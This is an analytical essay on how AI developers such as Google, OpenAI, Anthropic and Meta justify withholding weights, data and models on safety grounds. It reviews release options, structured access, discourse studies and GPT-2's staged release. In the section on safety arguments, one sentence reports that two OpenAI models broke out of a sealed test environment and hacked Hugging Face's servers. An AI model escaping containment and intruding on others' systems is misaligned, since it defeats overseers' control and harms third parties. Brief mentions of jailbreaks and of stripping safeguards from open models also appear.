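# How AI developers use safety to justify secrecy and restricted access

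## What AI developers keep closed and how they justify it

AI developers often decline to publish parts of their systems, or limit who may use them, and publicly state that they do so to prevent harm. Such a statement is a safety justification. The same restrictions can also protect trade secrets and hold back rivals, so researchers, customers and governments have reason to examine these justifications closely.

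In a typical recent case, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, on 30 September 2026 but kept it from the general public. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google said hackers might misuse Argon, so only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts would get it at first. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, defended the decision in a blog post: "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach." Wider access would start with paying customers, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, and Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch.

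The danger Google named is a good reason to give defenders access first, but it does less to explain why Google keeps other things closed in such a release. For example, customers who pay to use Argon over the internet never receive the model itself, even after the phased rollout ends.

### The things a developer can withhold

The most important thing a developer can keep closed is usually a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Developers can also withhold the training data, the methods (code, training settings and a paper explaining how the parts fit together) and the results of tests, including tests of dangerous abilities.

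Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups the parts of an AI system by what outsiders could do with them. Training data, documentation and test results help people analyse a model's risks, and she lists intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons for withholding them. Code, training settings and technical papers help people replicate a model, and her reasons for withholding those are competition, intellectual property and misuse. Misuse appears only in the second list, which suggests that a developer who cites danger as a reason for hiding test results needs a further argument. There may be one, since an attacker could learn from detailed results which tasks a model does well, but it differs from the argument for withholding weights.

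Two more items became prominent later. The first is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. A developer can show users the answer while hiding these steps. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that releasing this reasoning might make powerful models easier to jailbreak, or trick into bypassing their safeguards. Releasing it would also give competitors material for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The second item is access to the model as a whole, which Google restricted with Argon.

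Finally, a developer can conceal that a model exists. Solaiman puts this at the far end of her scale, where only a select group inside the company knows about a fully trained system. Outsiders can't assess the justification for a restriction they don't know about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that people there were debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. But a Brazilian account, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week earlier.

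### Release options between open and closed

Solaiman's scale has six options, which she drew from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Option | What outsiders get | What control the developer keeps | Example in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | All of it | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or limited versions first, more later | A chance to watch for misuse between steps | OpenAI's GPT-2, at its release in 2019 |
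| Hosted | A simple interface for entering requests and reading outputs | Monitoring, and the power to withdraw access | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with limited means to adapt the model | Monitoring, usage limits and withdrawal | OpenAI's GPT-3, at its original release |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Very little once copies circulate | Meta's OPT-175B |
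| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | None over the published copies | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model that runs on the developer's machines. Developers can also limit any option short of fully open release to approved people. This is weak protection for downloads, because an approved user can share the file. Staged release can also fail if a model leaks before the developer plans to release it. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

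Most developers therefore fall somewhere between "open" and "closed". A company can publish weights and hide the training data, or hide the weights and publish extensive test results. A single scale doesn't capture all these differences. Kembery and colleagues describe access as a combination of three choices: which aspect of the model, in what style (asking it questions, inspecting it, retraining it), and for which group of people. They consider a spectrum better than a simple split between open and closed, but think it can also mislead, since a small increase in access doesn't always bring a small increase in use or risk. Access to one part of a model can also reveal another. Solaiman notes that researchers worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by querying them through the API.

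Publishing a model also doesn't always make it accessible. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared two open-weight models with two closed ones. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised chips, even in compressed form, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers. Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or piece of a word), so it was much easier to use for someone with a laptop and a small budget. This complicates simple arguments for both open and closed release, because publishing a large model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it, and an easy interface can help an unskilled wrongdoer whether or not the weights are public.

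People who study openness do not agree on how to label AI systems. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* describes some approaches that place systems on a gradient, some that score them against criteria, and some that classify them only as open or closed. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that its model is open or closed unless they also know which parts are available, to whom, and in what form.

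### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) works out in detail the idea behind hosted and API releases. The developer lets people use a model but keeps the model file, so they cannot copy it. Users send requests and receive the model's responses, and the developer can refuse a request or withdraw access altogether.

Shevlane divides the necessary controls into use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Some are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others are procedural. For example, a company worried about amateur medical diagnosis could vet its customers rather than remove medical content from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. If a company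 trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, a user can retrain it until it complies.

He argues that withholding selected pieces of information works badly as an alternative, because there is often no point at which a user has enough how-to knowledge to do good but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they published in 2019. They feared offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot couldn't talk without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a working version.

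Structured access also lets the developer change its decisions after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that once a model has been downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor, limit or revoke use of that copy, repair its safeguards or retire it. They add that tests on the original reveal little about the altered versions that others make from it. This is a strong argument for caution about releasing weights, but it doesn't directly bear on whether a company should also hide its test results or training data. Shevlane himself warns against equating structured access with a lack of transparency. Outside researchers could, for instance, study a private model's inner workings through a controlled interface.

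### The form of a safety justification

Written out as an argument, a safety justification has four premises.

1. There is a particular danger, for example that criminals will use a model to break into hospital computers.
2. Disclosing this item would increase the danger.
3. Withholding the item would reduce the danger, at an acceptable cost.
4. The developer is the right party to decide.

The conclusion is that the developer should withhold the item. An announcement may leave out some of these steps, often the ones people disagree about.

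The second and third premises are separate claims, because disclosure might add to a danger that withholding does nothing to remove. A rival may already offer an equally capable model, or thieves may take the file anyway. Researchers call the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow its marginal risk. The danger may also arise inside the company. Keeping outsiders away from a model addresses the fear that they will misuse it, but if the fear is that the model will act outside its developers' control, a private model may be as dangerous as a public one. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded the general point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

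The justification also depends heavily on what counts as an "acceptable cost". Kembery and colleagues name three downsides of too much caution: people lose valuable uses of the model, fewer people control decisions about AI, and safety researchers can't do work that needs deep access. The last is a problem for a safety justification, because the restriction then adds to the kind of risk it is supposed to reduce. It is hard to say how large these downsides are. Kembery and colleagues also say that evidence on the benefits and risks of different kinds of access is generally lacking, so a developer who claims to have struck the right balance is mostly reporting a judgement.

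Shevlane considers the objection that structured access centralises power in companies with a commercial interest in selling AI services. He replies that someone else could make the decisions about access. Governments, for example, could set the rules, as they already do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing a model distributes power as widely as people suppose, because each user can use the model but has no say over how others use it. The second point seems right, but it doesn't show that the developer is entitled to decide, and the developer decides by default until a government or independent body steps in.

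Governments have begun to step in. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June 2026 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. Arab News notes that in the same month Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to models it had already released. These episodes show that one can accept everything a developer says about a danger and still want someone else to decide what to do about it, though they don't show that officials judged the danger correctly.

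### How wording makes a restriction look justified

Researchers can study the language of these statements as well as their premises. Critical discourse analysis closely examines how the wording of texts creates or protects power. Theo van Leeuwen, a linguist in that tradition, used texts about compulsory schooling to distinguish four ways in which language makes a practice appear legitimate. Each applies easily to AI. The example sentences below are invented.

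- Authority rests the decision on a person, an institution, a law or a custom: "We are limiting this release on the advice of our safety board and our national security partners."
- Moral evaluation ties the decision to a value, often through a single adjective: "A responsible laboratory does not hand out tools like this one."
- Rationalisation points to the purpose of the decision or to accepted knowledge: "Early access for defenders will give them time to repair their software before attackers catch up."
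- Storytelling, which van Leeuwen called mythopoesis, uses a tale in which the right choice brings reward or the wrong one brings ruin: "Another field once published first and asked questions later, and it spent a generation dealing with the results."

Real statements combine these categories. Kavukcuoglu's line about Argon is mostly rationalisation, since it presents phasing as the means to an end, but the word "safely" adds an evaluation. The categories help identify the part of a statement that an outsider could test. The invented sentence about defenders contains a prediction that could prove false, whereas the one about responsible laboratories is mainly meant to win approval. The categories don't determine whether a statement is true, since safety boards sometimes give good advice and cautionary tales sometimes fit the case.

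Securitisation theory, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), holds that an issue becomes a security issue through speech. A speaker with some standing declares that something valuable, such as a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence, and that ordinary rules are too slow or too weak to save it. This is only an attempt at securitisation unless the audience accepts the claim, which lets the speaker take exceptional measures. The theory studies what people are permitted to do once others believe in a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

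The fit with AI is partial. It is closest where a research community expects its members to publish and a developer claims that the danger overrides that expectation. It is looser for products, because companies routinely keep product designs secret and do not need an emergency to justify it. Not every safety justification invokes an existential threat, either. Google cited hackers, which are a serious but ordinary security problem.

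### Five questions for judging a justification

The form of the argument suggests five questions that a reader can put to any such statement without technical training.

1. Which danger is meant? "Misuse" covers spam and bioweapons alike. Until the developer says who might do what with the item, nobody can tell whether the restriction is proportionate. Google's answer for Argon, hackers, is fairly specific.

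2. Does withholding this item reduce that danger? The question needs a separate answer for each item. A fear of cyberattacks may justify vetting the people who use a model and yet give no reason to conceal where its training data came from.

3. Who outside the company can check? Google said it was giving the US government early access to Argon, voluntarily, and would collect feedback from testers. That is more than nothing, though the company chose to allow it. Toh and Jain make the general complaint that when developers classify their own systems under their own frameworks, the process is fast but lacks independent verification.

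4. Would commercial interest alone produce the same restriction? Keeping the weights of a leading model private protects what the company sells, so a profit-seeking developer with no safety concerns would probably do it too. Delaying a finished product usually costs money. Google's delay is therefore some evidence that concern about harm played a part, while its hold on the weights is hardly any. The evidence from delay is still imperfect, since a company short of computing capacity might also start with a few customers.

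5. What would end the restriction? A temporary measure should come with a condition, such as a test the model must pass or a date for review. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found companies' decisions about access to be often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". They pointed out that OpenAI's framework at the time spoke of restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Their remedy is for developers to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access, and to record what would have to change for a decision to change. With Argon, Google promised to gather feedback before a wide release. Gathering feedback is a step in a process, and a model can't pass or fail it.

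### Motive, sincerity and soundness

Only the fourth question concerns the developer's interests, and the answer to it can't settle the others. A laboratory that prints DNA to order and screens its customers' requests for dangerous sequences, for example, would gain if the law kept printing machines out of private hands, but that doesn't make its warning that someone might print a pathogen at home any less true. Rejecting an argument because of who gains from it is a version of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Motives are also often mixed, and a commercial motive doesn't count against a safety concern that accompanies it. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API partly for commercial reasons, as Shevlane says, and partly from concern that people could otherwise use it to mass-produce disinformation.

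A developer's motives matter when others have to take its word. Others can repeat published tests, so it matters little who ran them first. But when a company announces only that its tests were alarming, people have to rely on its account, and they rightly discount that account if the company stands to gain. A developer that withholds both a model and the evidence for withholding it therefore makes its own interests relevant. It can make them less relevant by letting someone independent examine the model and the evidence.

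Microsoft's researchers seem to have meant what they said about DialoGPT, and withholding one piece of code served no obvious commercial purpose, but it did little to stop anyone determined to use the chatbot. People can sincerely believe something is dangerous and still misjudge the size of the danger or choose the wrong remedy. They can also come to sincerely believe whatever suits their employer, and those beliefs need checking as much as cynical claims do.

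## What studies of company documents and news coverage found

Researchers have searched large collections of company texts about safety, and of newspaper articles about open and closed models, for patterns that a single announcement can't reveal. The two most substantial studies of company texts were not designed to examine secrecy or restricted access, so applying their findings to safety justifications requires an inference that doesn't always hold.

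### How companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, asked how the makers of popular chatbots describe safety in public. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based on market share, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing any of the words "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" or "mitigation". They kept the top 25 results for each company, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. They had collected all 75 documents by July 2025. Of these, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 were help pages or research material.

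The researchers then coded the documents by attaching labels to passages. De drafted labels such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations" from a random selection of the documents and revised them with Lima. The two tested the labels separately on more documents and adjusted them over several rounds, and De then coded the full set alone. Other labels, such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors", covered the style of argument.

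The study doesn't report how many of the 75 documents contain each pattern, and nearly all its quotations from Google come from two documents. It therefore shows that these companies talk in a certain way, but not how often. Its search words don't include "open", "release", "access" or "weights", so the links to restricted access below are inferences from its findings.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but they were vague about who would face consequences when a system hurt someone. Google, for example, urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules, warning that the wrong ones could "stifle innovation, or even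 reduce safety". In the same document, Google placed "companies and developers" at "the frontline of defense from bad actors".

A developer could easily use the frontline image to defend restricted access, since whoever guards the line presumably decides who crosses it. But vague accountability weakens the premise that the developer is the right party to decide. When a company withholds too much, most of the harm falls on the researchers and customers it turns away, and they usually have nobody to appeal to.

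Molina Avila (2025), in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, found a similar sharing of responsibility in a smaller set of OpenAI texts: Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, two video interviews, and the safety pages of the company's website from June 2024. Altman told the senators that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" but that "tool users do as well". Molina Avila also describes a double narrative in which AI may cause a catastrophe but may also solve humanity's greatest problems. This narrative would suit a developer that wants to build a powerful model and control who uses it, because the promised benefits are a reason to build it and the danger is a reason to restrict access.

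This is weak evidence about OpenAI's communication as a whole. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", which was bound to return talk about risks, and analysed only the parts of the hearing relevant to her theme. She acknowledges that other analysts could reach different conclusions from the same material, and warns against generalising.

The companies in De and colleagues' study also appealed to authority, in van Leeuwen's sense, by citing expertise and closeness to the technology. OpenAI states in its charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also announced a Safety and Security Committee and named its advisers, including the retired general Paul Nakasone.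 Anthropic publicised the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank, to the trust that is supposed to keep the company to its public mission.

A developer can extend the argument to access by saying that the people who know a model best should decide who gets it. This has some merit, because the developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else. But the developer knows more partly because the restriction keeps outsiders from examining the model, so its greater knowledge can't by itself justify keeping them out.

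Google wrote that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic", which doesn't fit a picture of companies claiming authority. De and colleagues interpret this statement as a way for Google to keep its authority over routine matters by treating transformative uses as exceptions. They may be right, but Google was also making a concession. If claiming authority and giving it up both count as ways of building it, it is hard to see what a company could write that would count against their interpretation.

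All three companies described safety as a process that never finishes. OpenAI originally used this idea to argue for release, writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Because laboratory tests can't anticipate everything people will do with a model, the company wanted to give "a steadily broadening group of people" access to its systems and learn from the results. The same premise can support holding a model back. If no amount of testing can show that a model is safe, there is always a reason to wait longer or admit fewer people. The premise is reasonable, but it can't explain why a company chose to release or restrict a model, because it supports either choice. It also makes it hard to say what would end a restriction.

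Comparisons with other dangerous technologies were common too. Anthropic argued that AI needs evaluations by pointing to the "continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections" at nuclear power stations and to the flight tests of new aircraft. Google compared AI with genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and space exploration. It cited the Outer Space Treaty and the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA.

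The nuclear comparison easily leads to restricted access, since nobody expects the public to be let into a reactor. But independent inspectors do enter nuclear plants, and regulators certify an aircraft before an airline can sell seats on it. A company that cites these industries to justify keeping the public away from a model should also accept inspectors it did not choose.

Some of what De and colleagues classify as metaphor is literal, such as Anthropic's statement that it tests whether its models could help people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can check whether a model has that ability, and treating the statement as a figure of speech hides the part of a safety justification that most needs checking. In their discussion, they also mention comparisons to "containment breaches" and "hazardous-material spills", but they don't identify a company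 document that contains them.

### Safety as the alternative to openness

*Openness Hype and Open Washing* (Greve, 2024), a master's research paper at McMaster University, deals more directly with the choice between open and closed development, using public documents from Meta, IBM and OpenAI. Greve found that OpenAI hardly used the word "open" outside its own name, and that it presented safety as the alternative to openness. In its charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In a footnote to a 2023 article, Altman wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", and that the company now wanted to work out how to share access to its systems safely. In a later safety update, OpenAI described restricting "high-value algorithmic secrets" to those who needed to know them.

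These passages are much closer to safety justifications than most of what De and colleagues quote, but they vary in quality. The charter's sentence doesn't specify a particular danger. Limiting who can see valuable algorithms is sensible security, but it also protects trade secrets.

Meta and IBM presented openness as the responsible choice. Meta wrote that openness leads to "better, safer products" and that outside developers could quickly find and fix problems in its models. Greve notes that Meta predicted an industry defined by open models, the kind of product it was releasing. IBM called itself a leader in open source, though customers had to pay for full use of Watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Meta and OpenAI therefore cited safety to defend opposite policies, and each policy suited the company that defended it. The comparison covers only three companies and comes from one analyst,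 but it shows that an appeal to safety is a poor guide to what a company will withhold.

### Counting the words at OpenAI

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked OpenAI's vocabulary across 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website, dated December 2015 to July 2025. They used software to reduce words to their basic forms and group related ones, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one concept. They then counted each concept by year and read a selection of the articles.

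Ethics terms (ethics, ethical, unethical, ethicist) appear in only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%. Eleven of those articles use such a term once, and the other five do so two or three times. The article that uses them most announced a new chief compliance officer, and mentioned ethics only because the word was in the title of his previous job at Uber. Terms in the safety group appear 687 times in 2024 alone.

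The table gives the yearly counts for six of the nine terms that Wilfley and colleagues highlight.

| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

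These are raw totals. Wilfley and colleagues don't say how many articles or words OpenAI published each year, and they don't adjust for growth. Suppose a company publishes 10 articles one year and 50 the next, and each mentions safety four times. The count rises from 40 to 200, although the number of mentions per article hasn't changed. OpenAI grew quickly after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so increased output probably explains part of the rise. A rate, such as mentions per 10,000 words, would account for changes in output.

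The table shows that OpenAI's mentions of safety rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024. Mentions of risk rose about ninefold and policy about sixfold, while mentions of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) fell from 57 to 40. Because so many terms rose together, some of the increase probably came from OpenAI publishing more. But publishing more would, on its own, have raised every term by about the same factor, so safety also became more common relative to these other terms.

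The number of OpenAI news articles labelled "Safety" rose from 2 in 2022 to 13 in 2023, then fell to 10 in 2024, even though mentions of safety nearly doubled that year. This is also fairly weak evidence, because the company sometimes relabels old articles.

The ethics and safety figures are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The 3.8% for ethics is a share of articles, while the 687 for safety is a number of mentions, and Wilfley and colleagues don't give the share of articles that mention safety. One long article about safety testing could add dozens of mentions. The yearly figures for ethics also add up to 16, the same as the number of articles, even though five of those articles use an ethics term more than once, so that row may count something narrower than the safety row does. The gap is so large that the basic finding still holds, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

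Some of the counted words also changed meaning over time. "Policy" reached 143 mentions in 2017, long before OpenAI wrote much about regulation. Most of the early mentions used the term from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. In that field, a policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. The count for "safety" has a similar but smaller problem. In 2019 OpenAI published a set of training environments called Safety Gym, whose name presumably added to that year's count.

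Wilfley and colleagues also used software to group common phrases by meaning, and labelled the groups by hand. On the website, phrases about governance, security and public engagement overlapped with phrases about safety engineering, while these topics were further apart in the company's research publications. If "safety" covers all of these topics on the website, a company that cites safety has not said which danger it means. The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers flattened data with many dimensions to fit on a page, which can push separate groups together.

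The research publications mention ethics more often. Wilfley and colleagues checked 180 and found an ethics term in 31 (17.2%). They suggest that academic readers and outside co-authors encourage such language, and two of the three publications that use it most had outside co-authors. Length could more simply explain at least part of the difference, because a long paper has more chances than a short web article to use any given word. The researchers kept 30 of the 31 for close coding. Because they chose these publications for containing an ethics term, the sample can show how OpenAI used such terms but not how often its research publications use them overall. In 24 of the 30, ethics terms appear three times or fewer.

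Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints. Their counts don't establish this, because ethics washing depends on what a company does as well as what it writes. OpenAI also hardly mentions ethics, which makes it an odd example of a company using ethical language to protect its reputation. They argue that safety language took over that role. This is possible, but showing it would require comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct, which they leave for later research.

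The main gap for restricted access is that none of the nine highlighted terms refers to openness, release or access. "Safety" was a common word on OpenAI's website by 2024, but these counts don't show how many of the 687 mentions defended keeping something closed.

### How newspapers present openness

*One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, a 2025 conference paper by Paris, Guo and Moon, examines how the press presents open AI models to the public. They coded 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025: 65 from *Le Monde*, 54 from *China Daily*, 45 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 32 from *The New York Times*, 22 from *The Washington Post* and 5 from *USA Today*. They included an article if at least one of its sentences was entirely about openness in AI, however loosely the journalist used the word "open".

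Of these articles, 147 (66%) mention at least one benefit of openness to society, 71 (32%) mention a risk to society, and 59 (26%) mention a benefit to the company that opens its model. An article can count in more than one group. The most common benefit, mentioned in 81 articles, is that people can adapt open models and build new things with them. Only 28 articles mention a gain in security or safety. The most common risk, mentioned in 44 articles, is misuse.

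So the press was not simply repeating the case for closed development, at least in articles that discuss openness. But the 66% depends heavily on which newspapers and months the researchers included. More than a third of the articles appeared after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *China Daily*, which Paris and colleagues say is not an independent outlet, supplied nearly a quarter of the articles and was consistently positive about openness.

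Paris and colleagues also recorded whether a newspaper presented each claim as opinion, either by attributing it to a person or organisation or by describing the matter as unsettled.

| Claim | Passages | Presented as opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness benefits society | 318 | 178 | 56% |
| Openness improves security or safety (included in the row above) | 45 | 39 | 87% |
| Openness creates risks for society | 136 | 87 | 64% |
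| Openness benefits the company | 108 | 41 | 38% |

Newspapers more often stated as fact that openness is dangerous (49 of 136 passages) than that it improves safety (6 of 45). This gives a modest advantage to developers who cite safety as a reason for staying closed, because readers are more likely to see their premise stated without an attribution such as "critics say."

The difference may not reflect bias, because some of the risks had already happened. One *Washington Post* article covered AI-generated sexual images of children, which people could produce by removing the safeguards from open models. Journalists can report such events much more easily than they can report as fact that openness makes the world safer, even if it does. The comparison also uses only 45 passages, coded by a single researcher.

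The claims most often stated as fact in newspapers were about corporate benefits. Newspapers reported that companies gain from opening their models through wider adoption, faster and cheaper development with outside help, and international influence. None of the categories that Paris and colleagues publish covers the commercial benefits of staying closed, such as charging for access or keeping methods from competitors.

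The 26% figure therefore can't be used to judge how well the press covers the business case for secrecy. Newspapers may have mentioned that case often. Paris and colleagues quote a *New York Times* article about a debate in China over whether companies should share new advances or keep them as "closely held company secrets". But someone who looks only at the results will see commercial reasons for opening a model and none for closing one, and may conclude that only open developers have a financial interest in the argument. That impression comes from how the researchers set up their categories. A fairer comparison would record the public and commercial effects of both policies.

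The search terms add to the imbalance because they were all variations on openness, such as "open source ai" and "open weights". The search could miss an article about a company that withheld a dangerous model if the journalist used none of those phrases.

### Motives, readers and real dangers

Analysts can't tell from published texts alone why a company wrote them. They would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to distinguish sincere fear from a wish to protect revenue. De and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public documents, and they recommend fieldwork with developers inside the companies. Molina Avila is less careful when she calls OpenAI's discourse "a strategic construction aimed at maintaining its leadership in the AI field". Her material is consistent with that interpretation, but also with the possibility that the company believes what it says and benefits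 from it.

None of these researchers tested how the texts affect readers. Molina Avila argues that talk of future catastrophe could lead governments to neglect present harms, and De and colleagues argue that companies' language leaves less room for outside oversight. Both effects are plausible. Paris and colleagues cite earlier research that found covering only the risks or only the benefits of an issue polarises opinion more, but they didn't survey readers of the 223 articles they studied. De and colleagues suggest surveys and controlled experiments. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people the same restricted release with a safety reason, a commercial reason or no reason, and ask whether they approve.

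As with van Leeuwen's categories, readers can't tell from the wording whether the danger is real, because only tests of a model can show whether it would help someone make a bioweapon.

All these studies also predate the restricted releases of 2026. Their latest documents date from July 2025, so they cover neither Google's announcement of Argon nor the government's customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6. Some of the older patterns may well have continued. Google's "phased approach" to Argon sounds much like OpenAI's earlier account of gradual release. But OpenAI was explaining why it thought it could release a product to the public, while Google was explaining why most people would have to wait. Companies may argue differently when defending a refusal. De and colleagues warn that corporate language about safety changes quickly. Anyone who repeats their search should add "access", "release"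 and "weights" to the search terms.

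## The claim that a model is too dangerous to release

Developers that withhold a whole model usually cite the risk of misuse. OpenAI did so in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, which could write plausible news stories. Anthropic did so in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws in software. Critics accused both companies of exaggerating. The accusation fits GPT-2 better, because Anthropic offered much more evidence and outsiders have confirmed a good part of it.

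### How the misuse argument works

The argument has four steps.

1. The model can do something that would help people who want to cause harm.
2. Those people can't get equally good help elsewhere.
3. The developer can't undo publication.
4. If the developer waits, defenders can use the time to make the harm rarer or less serious.

If all of this is true, the developer has a reason to wait until the defenders have done their work.

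When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting is attractive because a developer can still publish later but can't recall copies it has already published. On its own, though, this reason would justify withholding every model forever, since it applies to all of them. The case for waiting therefore also depends on defenders having something specific to do in the meantime, and on some idea of how long it will take them.

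Delaying a model's release is worthwhile, roughly, if *p* × *f* × *H* is greater than *L*. Here *p* is the probability that people would use the model to do serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *f* is the fraction of it that the delay would prevent, and *L* is the loss to everyone who goes without the model in the meantime. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why a warning about danger, which concerns only *p* and *H*, isn't enough to justify a delay. If attackers can build the same model themselves within weeks, *f* is close to zero and a delay achieves little, however dangerous the model is.

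A release is fully irreversible only when the weights can be downloaded. Under structured access the developer can withdraw the model, but some consequences remain, because an attacker who used it to find a flaw in banking software still knows about the flaw after losing access. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights, whereas Anthropic was deciding whom to admit to a service it controlled, so Anthropic needed the argument that some consequences last after access ends.

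### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. Citing these uses, OpenAI withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), its dataset and its training code. It published a much smaller version, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

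OpenAI made a more modest case for withholding the model than many people remember. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

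| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs to help others build detectors, and shared larger versions with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

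*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, describes the purpose of these stages as buying time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. Only the preparation for misuse corresponds closely to the argument above. OpenAI's partners used the time to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible people found its text, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use it, and two other universities studied bias and detection.

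### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI published its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), with the full model in November. The report divided potential wrongdoers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as those working for governments. The researchers watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns.

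Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. Few had explicit plans, and those discussing the idea showed little understanding of machine learning. The researchers attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to media attention after the first announcement. OpenAI's warning therefore seems to have prompted some of the interest it was worried about. This is a drawback of warning the public about a danger, although a small one in this case.

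This monitoring couldn't reveal much about the people most able to do damage, because skilled criminals and intelligence services don't usually plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Their finding therefore supports only the conclusion that amateurs weren't rushing to use the model.

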